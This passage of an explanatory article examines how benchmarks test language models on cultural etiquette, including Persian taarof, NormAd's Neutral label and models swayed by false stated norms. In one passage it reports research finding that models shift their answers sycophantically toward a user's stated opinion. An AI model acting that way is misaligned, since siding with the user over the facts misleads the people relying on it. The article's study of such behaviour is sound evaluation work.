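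Translating the scenarios into Persian made a much larger difference. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and scores rose by 33.1 points for GPT-4o, 25.2 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 12.8 for Llama 3 and 11.0 for Dorna. *TARAZ* (2026), which introduces a Persian short-answer benchmark, cites these gains in arguing that English-only tests do not show real understanding of the target language. The models can produce far more taarof than they do in English. But a model that simply declined more offers in Persian would show the same gain, so the negative scenarios are needed to tell whether the models also recognise better when to use it.

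To test for the effect of gender, the researchers made 110 matched pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a neighbour met on a walk in the park invites the model to dinner, and the two versions differ only in whether the neighbour is a man or a woman. The model should decline at first in both versions, so this is an invariance pair. All five models did better with women. The difference was statistically significant for GPT-4o (43.6% with women and 30.9% with men, a gap of 14 scenarios) and Claude 3.5 Haiku (46.4% and 32.7%, a gap of 15).

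Some of the apparently correct answers came with stereotyped reasons. GPT-4o declined to let a woman pay for dinner because it was "customary in our culture for the man to cover the meal". Claude insisted on staying behind with the camping gear because it wasn't safe for a woman to be alone. In both cases, the model's character was a friend of no stated gender. Insisting is the right behaviour under taarof, but a rule about protecting women would fail when the other person was a man.

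Some non-Iranian participants gave the same kind of reason, including one who said that "as a gentleman" he wouldn't let a woman pay. Some of the behaviour scored as correct, in both people and models, may therefore have nothing to do with taarof.

The gender gap may not be entirely an error. Gohari Sadr and colleagues cite research suggesting that Iranians may use more taarof with women, and they leave open whether the models distort Iranian expectations or reflect a real difference. If Iranians do treat the two versions of a scenario differently, some of these pairs are not true invariance pairs.

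### Polite replies that break the norm

Taarof is a form of politeness, but a response can be polite without following it, so an existing politeness classifier can't reliably score it. The researchers ran Polite Guard, an open-source classifier from Intel, on Llama 3's responses to the positive scenarios. It rated 84.5% of them "polite" or "somewhat polite", but only 41.7% met the Persian norm. At least 42.8% of the responses were therefore rated polite but did not meet the norm.

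When a colleague offered Llama 3 some of their lunch, it thanked them warmly and asked what it was. When a stranger in a grocery store remarked that the good things are always on the high shelves, it cheerfully asked for help with a jar of saffron. Both replies would be fine in many countries, but by the rules of taarof, Llama 3 should have first refused the lunch, and it should have hesitated before asking the stranger for anything.

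### What fine-tuning changed

Gohari Sadr and colleagues then trained Llama 3 on 345 of the scenarios and tested it on the other 105, keeping each original and its variants in the same set. They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate good responses, with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains it to prefer a good response over a bad one to the same scenario.

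The paper reports the test results as percentages, and these fit only a test set of 78 positive and 27 negative scenarios. That makes it possible to work out the counts:

| Llama 3 on the test set | Positive, of 78 | Negative, of 27 | Overall | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29 (37.2%) | 17 (63.0%) | 43.8% | 0.00 |
| After SFT | 46 (59.0%) | 21 (77.8%) | 63.8% | 0.37 |
| After DPO | 62 (79.5%) | 19 (70.4%) | 77.1% | 0.50 |
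| Always performs taarof | 78 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 74.3% | 0.00 |

The improvements of 21.8% and 42.3% that the abstract reports for SFT and DPO are percentage-point gains on the positive scenarios only. DPO more than doubled the score on those scenarios and brought it close to the native speakers' 81.8%, although the native speakers answered a different selection of scenarios.

On the negative scenarios, DPO's gain of 7.4 points amounts to two more correct answers out of 27. Those 27 scenarios come from only nine originals, so better answers to the variants of one original could account for the whole gain. On the training scenarios, DPO's negative score fell from 86.6% to 85.7%. It's safest to assume that DPO had no effect on the negative scenarios.

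DPO's result is still decent, even though its overall score is only 3 points above that of the always-taarof model. A model that had learned to perform taarof everywhere would have lost most of its correct answers on the negative scenarios, and the DPO model didn't. Its restraint depended on something in the scenarios, though that could have been a surface cue.

The SFT model scored 95.0% on its training scenarios but 63.8% on the test set, so a lot of what it learned was specific to the training examples.

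Putting 12 worked examples in the prompt, one for each topic, is simpler than SFT and raised Llama 3's score on positive scenarios nearly as much, from 37.2% to 57.6%. Llama 3 evidently had some ability that the plain prompt didn't bring out. But the examples may simply have made the model more inclined to refuse everything, which a score on positive scenarios alone wouldn't show.

GPT-4 wrote some of the training responses and also judged the results, so part of the gain may reflect GPT-4's version of taarof. Its judgments could depend on fine distinctions. In one scenario, a grandfather offers his grandchild the front seat of the car. Both before and after SFT, the model asked to sit in the back, which left the front seat to the grandfather. The response from before SFT gave the view as the reason and failed, while the one from after SFT gave not wanting to take the grandfather's seat as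 the reason and passed.

### Newer Persian tests and the opposite asymmetry

All five models date from 2024, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. Researchers still cite their scores. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, uses the TaarofBench results as its main evidence that models mistake surface politeness for cultural appropriateness. The scores are useful for understanding the test's design but are a poor guide to what current models can do.

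Branco and colleagues instead criticize TaarofBench for covering only one very particular kind of interaction. A high score would indeed be little evidence of how well a model understands Persian culture in general.

DivanBench, a broader test from February 2026, covers 81 Persian customs and superstitions, including taarof. For each one, Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat (*Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models*, 2026) wrote one story in which people follow the custom and one in which they break it. The model has to say whether the people acted according to Persian tradition. In one pair, an elderly aunt enters the room, and the younger relatives either stand up or greet her warmly from their seats.

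The researchers tested seven small open models. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Accepts kept customs | Rejects broken customs | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 73% | 0.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84% | 43% | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92% | 31% | 0.23 |
| Dorna2 8B | 91% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Qwen2 7B | 84% | 19% | 0.03 |

Six of the seven models did better on the positive stories, the reverse of the TaarofBench result. The two findings are compatible because a model tends to accept what people offer when it plays a character and to answer yes when it judges a story. Accepting is right in most of the negative role-play scenarios, and yes is right for all the positive stories.

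Sakhaeirad and colleagues suggest that Persian texts mostly mention customs with approval, so a word like "taarof" leads a model to answer yes whatever happens in the story. They did not test this, and the stories' wording may also affect the answers. For example, the relatives who stay seated are described as comfortable and warm, which could sway a model that goes by tone. The researchers acknowledge that their phrasing may give models cues, and nobody outside the team validated the items.

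They also report that extra Persian training made a model less discerning, since Dorna2, which they describe as an adaptation of Llama 3.1, rejects far fewer stories with broken customs than Llama 3.1 does. Most of that change is a stronger tendency to answer yes, and accuracy averaged over both kinds of story fell only from 68% to 60.5%. Still, Persian training did not help, and the original Dorna also scored slightly below Llama 3 on the positive scenarios in TaarofBench (40.7% against 41.7%).

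*Do Large Language Models Understand Double Mismatches?* (March 2026), a smaller study, found a similar limit in GPT-4's use of Persian grammar. The model correctly used a plural pronoun for one person to show respect, but missed a rarer construction that conveys respect and intimacy together. GPT-4 is older than any of the models in the TaarofBench study, so this doesn't settle what newer models can do either.

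### Turning the coffee and the tea into a minimal pair

The coffee and tea scenarios contrast a situation that calls for taarof with one that doesn't, but they are far from a minimal pair. The model plays a junior employee in one and a chief executive in the other. The occasion and the item offered also differ, and only the tea is described as "special" and "traditional".

A model could get both right by declining offers from superiors and accepting those from subordinates. Or it could accept anything that the speaker calls special. That word also appears in another published negative scenario, in which a guest at a gala dinner should accept a "special souvenir". Being a chief executive doesn't settle the answer by itself, since in another item a chief executive should at first refuse a glass of water from a board member. (The employee's phrase "my culture" also suggests someone who may not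 be Iranian, which raises the separate problem of applying a norm to outsiders.)

A minimal pair could change only the number of offers. Sakhaeirad and colleagues describe the correct form of taarof as refusing twice and accepting the third time. TaarofBench also has an item in which a guest has already declined chocolate a couple of times and, when the host insists, should take a piece. The pair could read:

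> We are in an office in Tehran. I am your boss, and you would like some coffee. While I am pouring myself a cup, I offer you one for the first time. What do you say?

> We are in an office in Tehran. I am your boss, and you would like some coffee. While I am pouring myself a cup, I offer you one for the third time. What do you say?

The employee should politely decline in the first version and accept in the second, so a model that always declines or always accepts has a pair accuracy of zero. Rank, occasion and object are now the same in both versions.

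Both versions need to say that the employee wants coffee. Otherwise, a third refusal could be sincere and acceptable, and the second version would have no clear answer. Cultural Atlas, one of TaarofBench's sources, notes that guests who really are full may have to refuse firmly.

This pair is only an illustration, and native speakers would have to review it before use. They might say that an employee would accept a boss's second offer, or that three rounds are normal at a dinner but excessive over office coffee. Opinions could also differ by age or region, a limitation that Sakhaeirad and colleagues acknowledge for their own items.

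A benchmark of such pairs would need more variety, because a model could learn that "first" means decline and "third" means accept. Some pairs could change the purpose of the offer instead. The boss might offer the employee a cup of coffee in one version and ask the employee to taste a new coffee in the other, before the boss orders it for the office. Refusing to taste it would be unhelpful, as it would be for the student in the cooking class. This change is closer to the point of the original tea scenario, because it tests whether the model can tell a ritual offer from a real request.

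## Scenarios to which the rule does not apply

A judgment test whose only two answers are that the norm was kept or broken can be used only with stories to which the norm applies. It therefore can't show whether a model would wrongly call Jun rude for opening a parcel containing a spare part he ordered.

Recent tests still offer only two answers. In one task from *CLUE* (2026), a model reads a conversation in Mandarin and decides whether one turn follows or violates the social expectations for that kind of turn. The model is told not to invent social rules, but it must still pick an answer if it finds no relevant rule.

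*NormSAGE* (Fung et al., 2022) used a third label for norms irrelevant to a conversation and also scored relevance separately. Its test had 100 items, split evenly among the three labels. One older model got 67% right on relevance and 33% on the three labels. A program that called every norm relevant and then guessed whether the speakers had followed it would have scored about the same, because two thirds of the items were relevant.

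### How NormAd defines a Neutral story

NormAd, by Rao and colleagues, brought a third label, Neutral, into a large cultural benchmark. They used the NormAd method to make NormAd-ETI, a set of etiquette stories. The norms come from Cultural Atlas's etiquette pages on 75 countries and cover eating, visiting, gifts and basic manners. For each country and topic, GPT-4 Turbo wrote nine short stories: three in which a character follows a norm (Yes), three in which a character breaks one (No), and three in which the norm is irrelevant (Neutral). Each story ends by asking whether the character's conduct was acceptable, and the model under test answers yes, no or neither.

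GPT-4 Turbo also wrote a one-sentence rule for each story and a more abstract value behind the rule, so Rao and colleagues could test models on every story with three amounts of help. In one story, Michael empties his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The table shows what a model receives along with this story for each amount of help.

| Version | Context shown with the story |
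|---|---|
| Rule | Guests should leave a little food to signal abundance and appreciation. |
| Value and country | Appreciation of the host's effort; Egypt |
| Country only | Egypt |

The intended answer is no. This is the doubtful cell from Sam's dinner in Cairo.

For the Neutral stories, Rao and colleagues drew on norms from a different part of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which groups countries by heritage and their residents' answers to surveys about values. The instructions were to write a story in which someone ignores "a completely different" rule from the stated one. A Neutral story can therefore contain bad manners, as long as the stated rule doesn't cover them.

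GPT-4 then checked over three rounds whether each rule was relevant to its story, and the researchers regenerated stories that didn't fit their labels. In the examples given in GPT-4's instructions, a rule about declining an offer twice is relevant to a story in which someone accepts a drink at once, but a rule about praising the host's crockery is irrelevant to a story about an unannounced visit. Further checks removed 93 items and left 2,633.

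Crowd workers from the United States, Mexico and India reviewed a sample of 300 items and agreed with the label on 87% of them. The items covered 75 countries, so the workers mostly had to check the stories against the reference text rather than their own experience. Two graduate students who were shown the rule answered 480 items, and their combined answers were 95.6% correct. Students from India, China and South Korea, given the value and the country, answered 36 items about their own countries and got 91.6% right. No one was tested with only the country.

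NormAd's Yes and No stories are not minimal pairs. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new rule along with each story, so a country's Yes and No stories on the same topic may test different rules. In one Yes story, Sarah greets everyone before she sits down, and in one No story, Alice arrives ten minutes late. A model could get both right from general ideas about politeness.

### Does agreement bias explain the results?

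In the original 2024 study, models did best on Yes stories, worse on No stories and worst on Neutral ones. The five best models averaged only 42% on Neutral stories even when shown the rule, while the two students scored 98%. That comparison is fair only if the students, like the models, had no explanation of what "neither" meant.

Rao and colleagues suggested that models have an agreement bias, meaning a tendency to answer yes whatever the content. They also mentioned sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user, but it can't explain much here because the prompts contain no user opinion. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) compared a model's estimates when an unnamed person held a belief with its estimates when the user held it. They found sycophantic shifts across three tasks, one of which used NormAd stories, so models can be sycophantic about etiquette when the user expresses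 an opinion.

A general tendency to answer yes is easier to test. It should make models miss broken norms and answer yes to the Neutral stories they get wrong. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, the November 2026 audit of NormAd, provides the figures for five small open models and two much stronger commercial ones, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna.

When shown the rule, the seven models averaged 92% on both Yes and No stories, but 47% on Neutral ones. Qwen3.5-9B got 99% of the No stories right but only 9% of the Neutral ones. A model strongly biased towards answering yes would have missed many of the No stories.

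The published averages imply that each model gave about 150 wrong "yes" answers and about 320 wrong "no" answers, so at least three in five of the misjudged Neutral stories must have received a "no". We would expect this from models that match a rule to any action. If the rule tells guests to praise the crockery and the story mentions no praise, such a model treats the guest as having broken the rule.

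Overall, the models do lean towards yes when they see only a country, getting 86% of Yes stories right but only 66% of No stories. When GPT-5.6 Luna had to choose between yes and no, it accepted 40% of the norm-breaking stories and rejected only 3% of the norm-keeping ones. But a model that didn't know the customs would do the same, because much of the conduct in these stories looks harmless to an outsider. Ministral-3B, the weakest of the seven, didn't show this lean and rejected 90% of the norm-keeping stories.

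Research outside etiquette doesn't support a general agreement bias either. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models on questions about legal texts, worded in several ways. In English, replacing a choice such as "valid" or "void" with a yes/no question raised the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%. When the question became "Do you disagree…?", so that "no" expressed agreement, four of the five models still answered "no" more often than the neutral wording would predict. German and Polish showed no clear pattern, and results from legal questions may not apply to etiquette. Cheung, who studies moral judgments, told 404 Media that models' "yes-no bias" was surprising because humans don't show it. Cheung's study suggests that companies' fine-tuning may introduce the bias, in which case its strength could differ between models.

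Agreement bias may have been stronger in some of the 2024 models, most of which the audit didn't rerun. But Mistral 7B, from that generation, got 98% of Yes stories, 93% of No stories and 27% of Neutral stories right when shown the rule, so its difficulty with Neutral stories was far larger than any lean towards yes.

### What "Neutral" means when the rule is hidden

The auditors' main objection is about construct validity, which is whether a score measures the ability it is named for. A story is Neutral only relative to a particular rule, and the country-only prompt does not include that rule.

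In one Neutral item, Maria arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving. The paired rule says to dress neatly and avoid old or dirty clothes. The prompt names Peru, although the benchmark's records give Austria as the story's source. These are the answers of two models:

| Version | Context shown with the story | GPT-5.6 Luna | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Dress neatly, with no old or dirty clothes. | Neither | Yes |
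| Value and country | Personal presentation; Peru | Yes | Yes |
| Country only | Peru | No | Yes |

In all three rows, the benchmark counts only "neither" as correct. This makes sense in the first row, since a rule about clothes can't settle whether Maria greeted her host properly. But in the last row, a reader can't tell that the question was about clothes.

Maria's visit also involves other norms. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) reprints some of NormAd's rules, including one from Sudan that guests should arrive no more than ten minutes early. Peruvians presumably have views about arrival times and greetings too. GPT-5.6 Luna may even have answered "no" because Maria arrived early. Right or wrong, that answer would address the question in the prompt, while the official answer depends on a clothing rule that the model isn't shown.

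The problem affects every Neutral story. The auditors used a corrected release with 2,615 stories, 797 of them Neutral, and in none of these does the prompt name the country for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the story. (The correction replaced 219 Neutral stories. A search for wording that reveals the verdict flagged 10 of the replacements, but only 1 of the stories they replaced.)

This changes how to read the scores:

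| Model | Rule | Value and country | Country only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.8% | 71.5% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.5% | 62.6% | 55.9% |
| Mean of all seven | 78.4% | 61.2% | 54.6% |

Neutral stories make up 30.5% of the set, so a model that never answered "neither" but classified every other story correctly would score 69.5%. In the country-only version, Gemini 3.8 Flash got every Neutral story wrong and scored 65.3% overall, so it classified 94% of the Yes and No stories correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna classified 80% of them correctly. A reader who relied on the overall scores would greatly underestimate how well both models apply rules of etiquette.

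In the original study, the best models scored 51% to 56% when given only a country. Those scores included Neutral stories whose rule was hidden, so missing cultural knowledge can't explain the whole shortfall there either.

### Separate questions for applicability and conformity

NormAd's three answers combine applicability and conformity. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* separates them with two new prompts. In the applicability prompt, a model chooses between a sentence stating that the rule bears on the character's action and one stating that it doesn't. The auditors removed the story's closing question about acceptability from this prompt so that it wouldn't distract from relevance. The conformity prompt allows only a yes or no answer and is limited to the 1,818 stories to which the rule applies.

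The table gives Youden's J, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score.

| | Rule | Value and country | Country only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Applicability** | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.807 | 0.513 | 0.150 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.808 | 0.381 | 0.110 |
| Mean of all seven | 0.629 | 0.237 | 0.045 |
| **Conformity** | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.965 | 0.935 | 0.878 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.964 | 0.719 | 0.568 |
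| Mean of all seven | 0.876 | 0.679 | 0.534 |

Conformity falls as the context shrinks, as it should in a test of cultural knowledge. When the context no longer includes the rule, a model has to rely on what it learned in training, and Gemini 3.8 Flash evidently learned many more of these rules than GPT-5.6 Luna.

Applicability falls almost to zero, but in the country-only version this reflects the labels more than the models. The applicability prompt in that version asks whether the country's norms bear on the action. For Maria in Peru, "yes" is a sensible answer, and a person who knows etiquette well might well give it, but the benchmark counts it as wrong. The published rates imply that GPT-5.6 Luna answered "yes" for about 77% of Neutral stories and Gemini 3.8 Flash for about 83%.

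The middle column is better evidence of a real weakness. A value such as "personal presentation" still indicates what the hidden rule was about, so a careful reader can often tell that the rule has little to do with greeting a host. The students from India, China and South Korea got about 92% of Neutral stories right in this version. But they saw only a dozen, and the auditors collected no new human answers.

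### Defining "neither"

NormAd's prompt doesn't explain "neither". A model could take it to mean that the rule is irrelevant, that the case is borderline or that the story gives too little information. The auditors tried several rewordings. One defines "neither" to mean that the rule doesn't apply. Another defines all three answers. A third, a control, adds no definition and only tells models to choose "neither" when a case is clearly neither of the other two. A fourth replaces the three answers with four that combine relevant or irrelevant with acceptable or unacceptable.

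The table shows the average share of stories that the seven models judged correctly.

| Prompt | Neutral, rule shown | Yes and No, rule shown | Neutral, country only | Yes and No, country only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 92% | 5% | 76% |
| Control | 66% | 89% | 19% | 68% |
| Defines "neither" | 80% | 79% | 17% | 70% |
| Defines all three answers | 73% | 93% | 8% | 75% |
| Four answers | 94% | 55% | 69% | 36% |

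When the rule was shown, defining "neither" raised the score on Neutral stories by 33 points. The control raised it by 19 points, so more than half of the gain could have come from a reminder that "neither" was an acceptable answer. Without the control, a designer might credit the whole gain to a clearer definition.

Defining "neither" also lowered the score on the Yes and No stories by 13 points, because models now gave that answer too often. Overall accuracy therefore barely rose, from 78% to about 79%. Defining all three answers raised the Neutral score by 26 points without lowering scores on the other stories, which brings overall accuracy to about 87%. This looks like the best of the five prompts for a designer who has to keep a single three-answer question.

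No definition helped much when the prompt named only a country. The four-answer prompt seems to be an exception, since models got 69% of Neutral stories right with it, but it also led them to call 59% of the Yes and No stories irrelevant.

### Small models that confuse "broken" with "irrelevant"

Asking separately whether a rule applies is useful only if models answer the question as written. The auditors checked this by comparing models' answers for stories in which someone follows the norm with their answers for stories in which someone breaks it. The rule applies equally to both kinds of story, so a model should call it irrelevant equally often in each.

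Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna passed. When shown the rule, each called it irrelevant at nearly the same rate whether the character had followed it or broken it, with a difference of less than one percentage point. The five small models called the rule irrelevant 38 points more often, on average, when the character had broken it, with gaps ranging from 6 points for Qwen3.5-9B to 60 for Ministral-3B. For example, a small model may answer that the rule about leaving food doesn't bear on Michael's empty plate because Michael didn't follow it.

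The auditors call this conflation and suggest that small models may not represent the two ideas separately. The wording could also be partly responsible, because "the rule-of-thumb bears on the action" is an unusual phrase that a weak model might interpret as "the action fits the rule". The size of the gap changed sharply with the wording of the question, which is at least consistent with this explanation.

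Written reasoning seems to help. When Gemma 4, one of the small models, wrote a short rationale before answering, its gap fell from 56 points to 15. Its two runs also used different software, so the rationale may not explain the whole drop. GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no gap even without a rationale, so a model can keep the two questions apart without written reasoning. The audit can't establish whether size, training or reasoning matters, because it included only two strong models and all three factors varied together.

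In the country-only version, the small models' average gap shrank to 2 points. This isn't an improvement, because several of them called the norms irrelevant to nearly every story, which left little room for a difference.

The audit covers only one benchmark, so other three-label tests may not have the same faults. Anyone who builds such a test can run the same comparison, since it needs only the existing labels.

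### Labelling applicability in a matched set

The audit recommends that future benchmarks label explicitly whether a rule applies, define every answer, and score conformity only where a stated rule applies. It also recommends reporting the two scores separately, along with the conflation gap.

Matched scenarios suit this well. Jun's story can vary both the parcel and what he does with it:

| What Mei hands over | Jun puts it aside | Jun opens it |
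|---|---|---|
| A present | The custom applies, and Jun keeps it. | The custom applies, and Jun breaks it. |
| A spare part that Jun ordered | The custom does not apply. | The custom does not apply. |

Whether the custom applies should depend only on the row, so each row is an invariance pair for that question. The top row is also a minimal pair for the question of whether Jun kept the custom. A model that confuses broken rules with irrelevant ones will give different answers about whether the custom applies within the top row, and a model that treats every parcel as a gift will answer that question incorrectly in the bottom row. Researchers can count these errors pair by pair, whereas NormAd's unmatched stories only allow them to compare average rates.

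The spare-part scenario is also a harder test of relevance than NormAd's Neutral stories. A model can reject a rule about clothes because a Neutral story mentions no clothes, without considering when the rule holds. Such topic matching may partly explain the two strong models' applicability scores of about 0.81. It wouldn't help with the spare-part scenario, which involves a parcel, a giver and a recipient, just as the gift scenario does.

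A country-only version needs different evidence for its labels. One good source can show that a custom exists, but an act's absence from a reference page doesn't prove that no custom covers it. The designer would have to ask people from Peru whether any custom there applies to what Maria did, and label the story "does not apply" only if they agree that none does.

The same separation is possible when models write free-form replies. Cheng and colleagues generated 40 prompts for each NormAd norm, including control prompts to which the norm doesn't apply. One language model picks out the norms relevant to a prompt, and a second checks whether the reply violates them. Cheng and colleagues also distinguish norms between people from norms between a person and an AI system. A chatbot can give advice that violates a rule about table manners, for example, but it can't break the rule itself because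 it doesn't eat.

Cheng and colleagues found violation rates from 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 23% for Gemini 2 Flash. These rates depend on the first step, because the second model can only detect violations of norms that the first model identified. They leave checking both steps against human experts to future work.

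## Keeping the scene fixed and changing the country, the language or the stated rule

Most of the pairs so far edit the story. Another design keeps the story the same and changes something else, such as the country's name, the language of the prompt or a sentence stating a custom. NormAd is a simple example, presenting each story with three amounts of help. If a model's answers don't vary by chance, any difference between its answers to the same story must come from the change. It is often harder to tell whether the answer should have changed.

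### One scene under eight conditions

CultureLens, the benchmark from *The Culture Within* (October 2026), has 9,261 records covering 75 countries. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese language model, extracted norms from Cultural Atlas and wrote a scene for each one without naming the country. It also wrote sentences of evidence that researchers can add or leave out. One record is very close to Jun's story:

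| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Scene | At a birthday party, a guest gives the host a wrapped present. What should the host do with it? |
| Country | The party takes place in Indonesia. |
| True norm | People do not open gifts immediately. |
| Contradictory norm | People open gifts immediately. |
| Documented option | The host should put the gift aside for later. |
| Contrasting option | The host should open it right away. |

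For each of the 3,495 records with a suitable norm, another sentence states a value behind the norm, for example that avoiding offence is important. The eight conditions use different combinations of evidence. The documented behaviour counts as correct in all eight, even when the prompt states the contradictory norm.

The models either choose between the two options or write open-ended advice. When they write advice, two other language models judge whether it matches the documented norm, without seeing which evidence the prompt contained. Human annotators agreed with each judge on about 86% of labels.

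Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct choices between the two options, followed by the percentage of free answers that matched the norm. The rows with a value cover only the 3,495 records that include a value.

| Evidence in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9 / 43.7 | 77.8 / 40.4 | 75.9 / 51.9 |
| Country | 75.6 / 58.2 | 83.7 / 63.2 | 87.3 / 74.5 |
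| Value | 81.6 / 64.3 | 94.1 / 60.8 | 93.4 / 75.1 |
| True norm | 85.6 / 76.0 | 97.8 / 77.4 | 95.3 / 82.4 |
| Country and value | 85.4 / 75.9 | 93.5 / 77.8 | 95.5 / 88.8 |
| Country and true norm | 93.4 / 92.6 | 98.1 / 93.1 | 98.3 / 95.5 |
| True norm, value and country | 94.7 / 93.2 | 98.9 / 91.8 | 99.5 / 98.1 |
| Country and contradictory norm | 36.0 / 17.6 | 29.1 / 16.2 | 44.0 / 42.9 |

The researchers chose these small and medium-sized open models because they needed access to the models' internal workings. Stronger models may behave differently.

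Stating a true norm helped much more in free answers when the prompt also named the country. Without a country, the models often rejected customs that differed from their default advice. For example, when the prompt included the rule that people point with their chins, Gemma answered that it was a trick question, but it accepted the custom when the prompt also set the scene in Samoa.

### Why models do well with no country

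With no cultural evidence, the models chose the documented option 70% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Their default answers about good manners may often match the documented norm, or the two options may hint at the answer.

The models do have strong defaults. In free answers without evidence, they matched the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other 70. The researchers read 45 of the failed answers for those 70 countries. Nearly all recommended a specific behaviour that went against the local norm, and the behaviour usually reflected the direct, punctual and egalitarian manners of a Western office. For example, one answer called a fifteen-minute delay unprofessional.

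When the models chose between two options, the advantage for English-speaking countries shrank to 8 points for Llama and 11 for Qwen, and Gemma did slightly worse on those countries than on the rest. A default to the norms of English-speaking countries therefore can't explain most of the two-option scores.

Gemma's defaults do not fully explain its two-option score of 77.8%. Its free answers fully matched the documented norm in 40.4% of records and partly matched it in at most 26.5%. If Gemma had chosen the documented option only in those records, it would have scored at most about 67%. So in at least a tenth of the records, it chose the documented option even though its free advice had gone against it.

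One possible reason is the wording of the options. DeepSeek was told to write two options of similar length, detail and tone, but the contrasting action could be impolite. A model that isn't given the country may therefore pick the more considerate action. Another possible reason is that only the two-option prompt included instructions to think about relevant cultural norms and to reason before answering.

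A designer could separate these explanations by showing the options without the scene and by giving both formats the same instructions. DeepSeek also had to write the documented answer as option A, so a tendency to choose A would inflate the scores unless the researchers shuffled the options before testing.

For now, the no-evidence score is a better baseline than 50%. Relative to that score, naming the country improved two-option accuracy by only 6 to 11 points, compared with 15 to 23 points for free answers.

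### When the stated norm is false

When the prompt named the country but also stated a norm that contradicted the country's own, two-option accuracy fell to between 29% and 44%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so these models were mostly choosing the option that the false statement supported. Free answers showed the same pattern. Llama described declining a second helping in Sweden as polite when the prompt gave only the country, but as impolite when the prompt stated the opposite norm.

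The same record with a true norm and with a contradictory norm forms an invariance pair, since the correct answer stays the same. The limits on pair accuracy from the earlier section show how few of these pairs the models can have got right in the two-option format:

| | Correct with the true norm | Correct with the contradictory norm | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 93.4% | 36.0% | 29.4–36.0% |
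| Gemma | 98.1% | 29.1% | 27.2–29.1% |
| Qwen | 98.3% | 44.0% | 42.3–44.0% |

Much of the accuracy in the first column comes from following whatever the prompt says, so that column alone is not enough to conclude that all three models have an excellent grasp of these customs.

How the prompt presents the contradictory norm also strongly affects the models' answers. The researchers kept its wording the same but changed its source, its position or the user's confidence in it. The table gives the percentage of free answers that still matched the true norm, in a sample of 400 records for Llama and Gemma and 200 for Qwen.

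| Presentation of the contradictory norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed to a guide to local customs | 6.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Plain statement after the country | 18.0 | 15.2 | 48.0 |
| Attributed to something the user heard | 30.5 | 45.0 | 86.0 |
| Plain statement before the country | 38.8 | 43.5 | 80.5 |
| Plain statement, then the user's doubt | 43.2 | 59.5 | 91.0 |

The three models almost never rejected a false norm that came with a respectable source. It is reasonable to trust a guide more than hearsay, but this much trust is a problem for systems that look up documents before answering. Qwen's lead over the other two models also disappeared when the norm had such a source, so the main benchmark score depends on how the norm is stated.

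Qwen gets 91% right when a false norm is followed by doubt, but only about 75% with the country alone, so the doubted norm seems to have helped it. When there are two obvious things to do, casting doubt on one points to the other. A model that always did the opposite of what the user doubted could score 100% in this condition without knowing any customs. The researchers tried these ways of presenting a norm only with contradictory norms. Adding the same doubt to true norms would expose this shortcut.

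### Missing knowledge or overridden knowledge

A model that follows a false norm may never have learned the true one. The simplest check is to ask about the same scene and give only the country, without a norm. Among the records that each model answered correctly in that condition, Llama kept the correct answer under a contradictory norm in 26% of cases, Gemma in 24% and Qwen in 52%. In the remaining cases, the false norm changed an answer that the model could otherwise get right.

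*The Culture Within* also reports tests that changed the models' internal processing. In a language model, a mechanism called attention lets later words draw on earlier ones. The researchers left the contradictory norm in the prompt but stopped Llama's and Gemma's answers from drawing on it. Qwen's architecture doesn't allow this, so they erased the norm from its internal processing before it could affect most of the answer. The table shows the percentage of free answers that matched the true norm.

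| Records and condition | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct from the country alone, norm available | 25.5 | 17.6 | 53.3 |
| Correct from the country alone, norm blocked or erased | 88.9 | 85.7 | 93.4 |
| Wrong from the country alone, norm available | 7.3 | 7.0 | 27.1 |
| Wrong from the country alone, norm blocked or erased | 13.9 | 25.8 | 22.9 |

Removing the norm's influence restored most of the answers the models already knew and few of the others. Blocking an equally long part of the scene had no comparable effect. In Llama and Gemma, blocking the norm in a narrow band of middle layers produced most of the improvement, and erasing a true norm showed that models take in true and false norms at the same depth.

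Much of this is expected, since an answer that can't draw on the norm should resemble an answer to a prompt without it. The internal tests add evidence about where in the model the norm starts to determine the answer. But a benchmark designer without access to a model's internals can still get the main result by comparing its answers with and without the contradictory norm.

When a model is given only the country, a correct answer doesn't always show that it knows the country, because its default answer may also be correct. The researchers allowed for this in a statistical analysis of the full benchmark, and correct answers from the country alone still predicted resistance to a false norm better than correct answers with no evidence did.

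### Training models to resist

The researchers next tried supervised fine-tuning. Their first version used prompts that named only the country. Their second added prompts with values, true norms and contradictory norms, along with answers that corrected the false statements. For Llama, they also trained a third version on scenes in which somebody makes a genuine request, such as a host asking a guest to keep their shoes on.

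The first three result columns give the percentage of Llama's free answers that matched the true norm for countries included in training. The last column gives the percentage of 500 sampled requests in which Llama did what a person in the scene asked.

| Training | Country alone | True norm | Contradictory norm | Request followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 93.3 | 17.3 | 74.9 |
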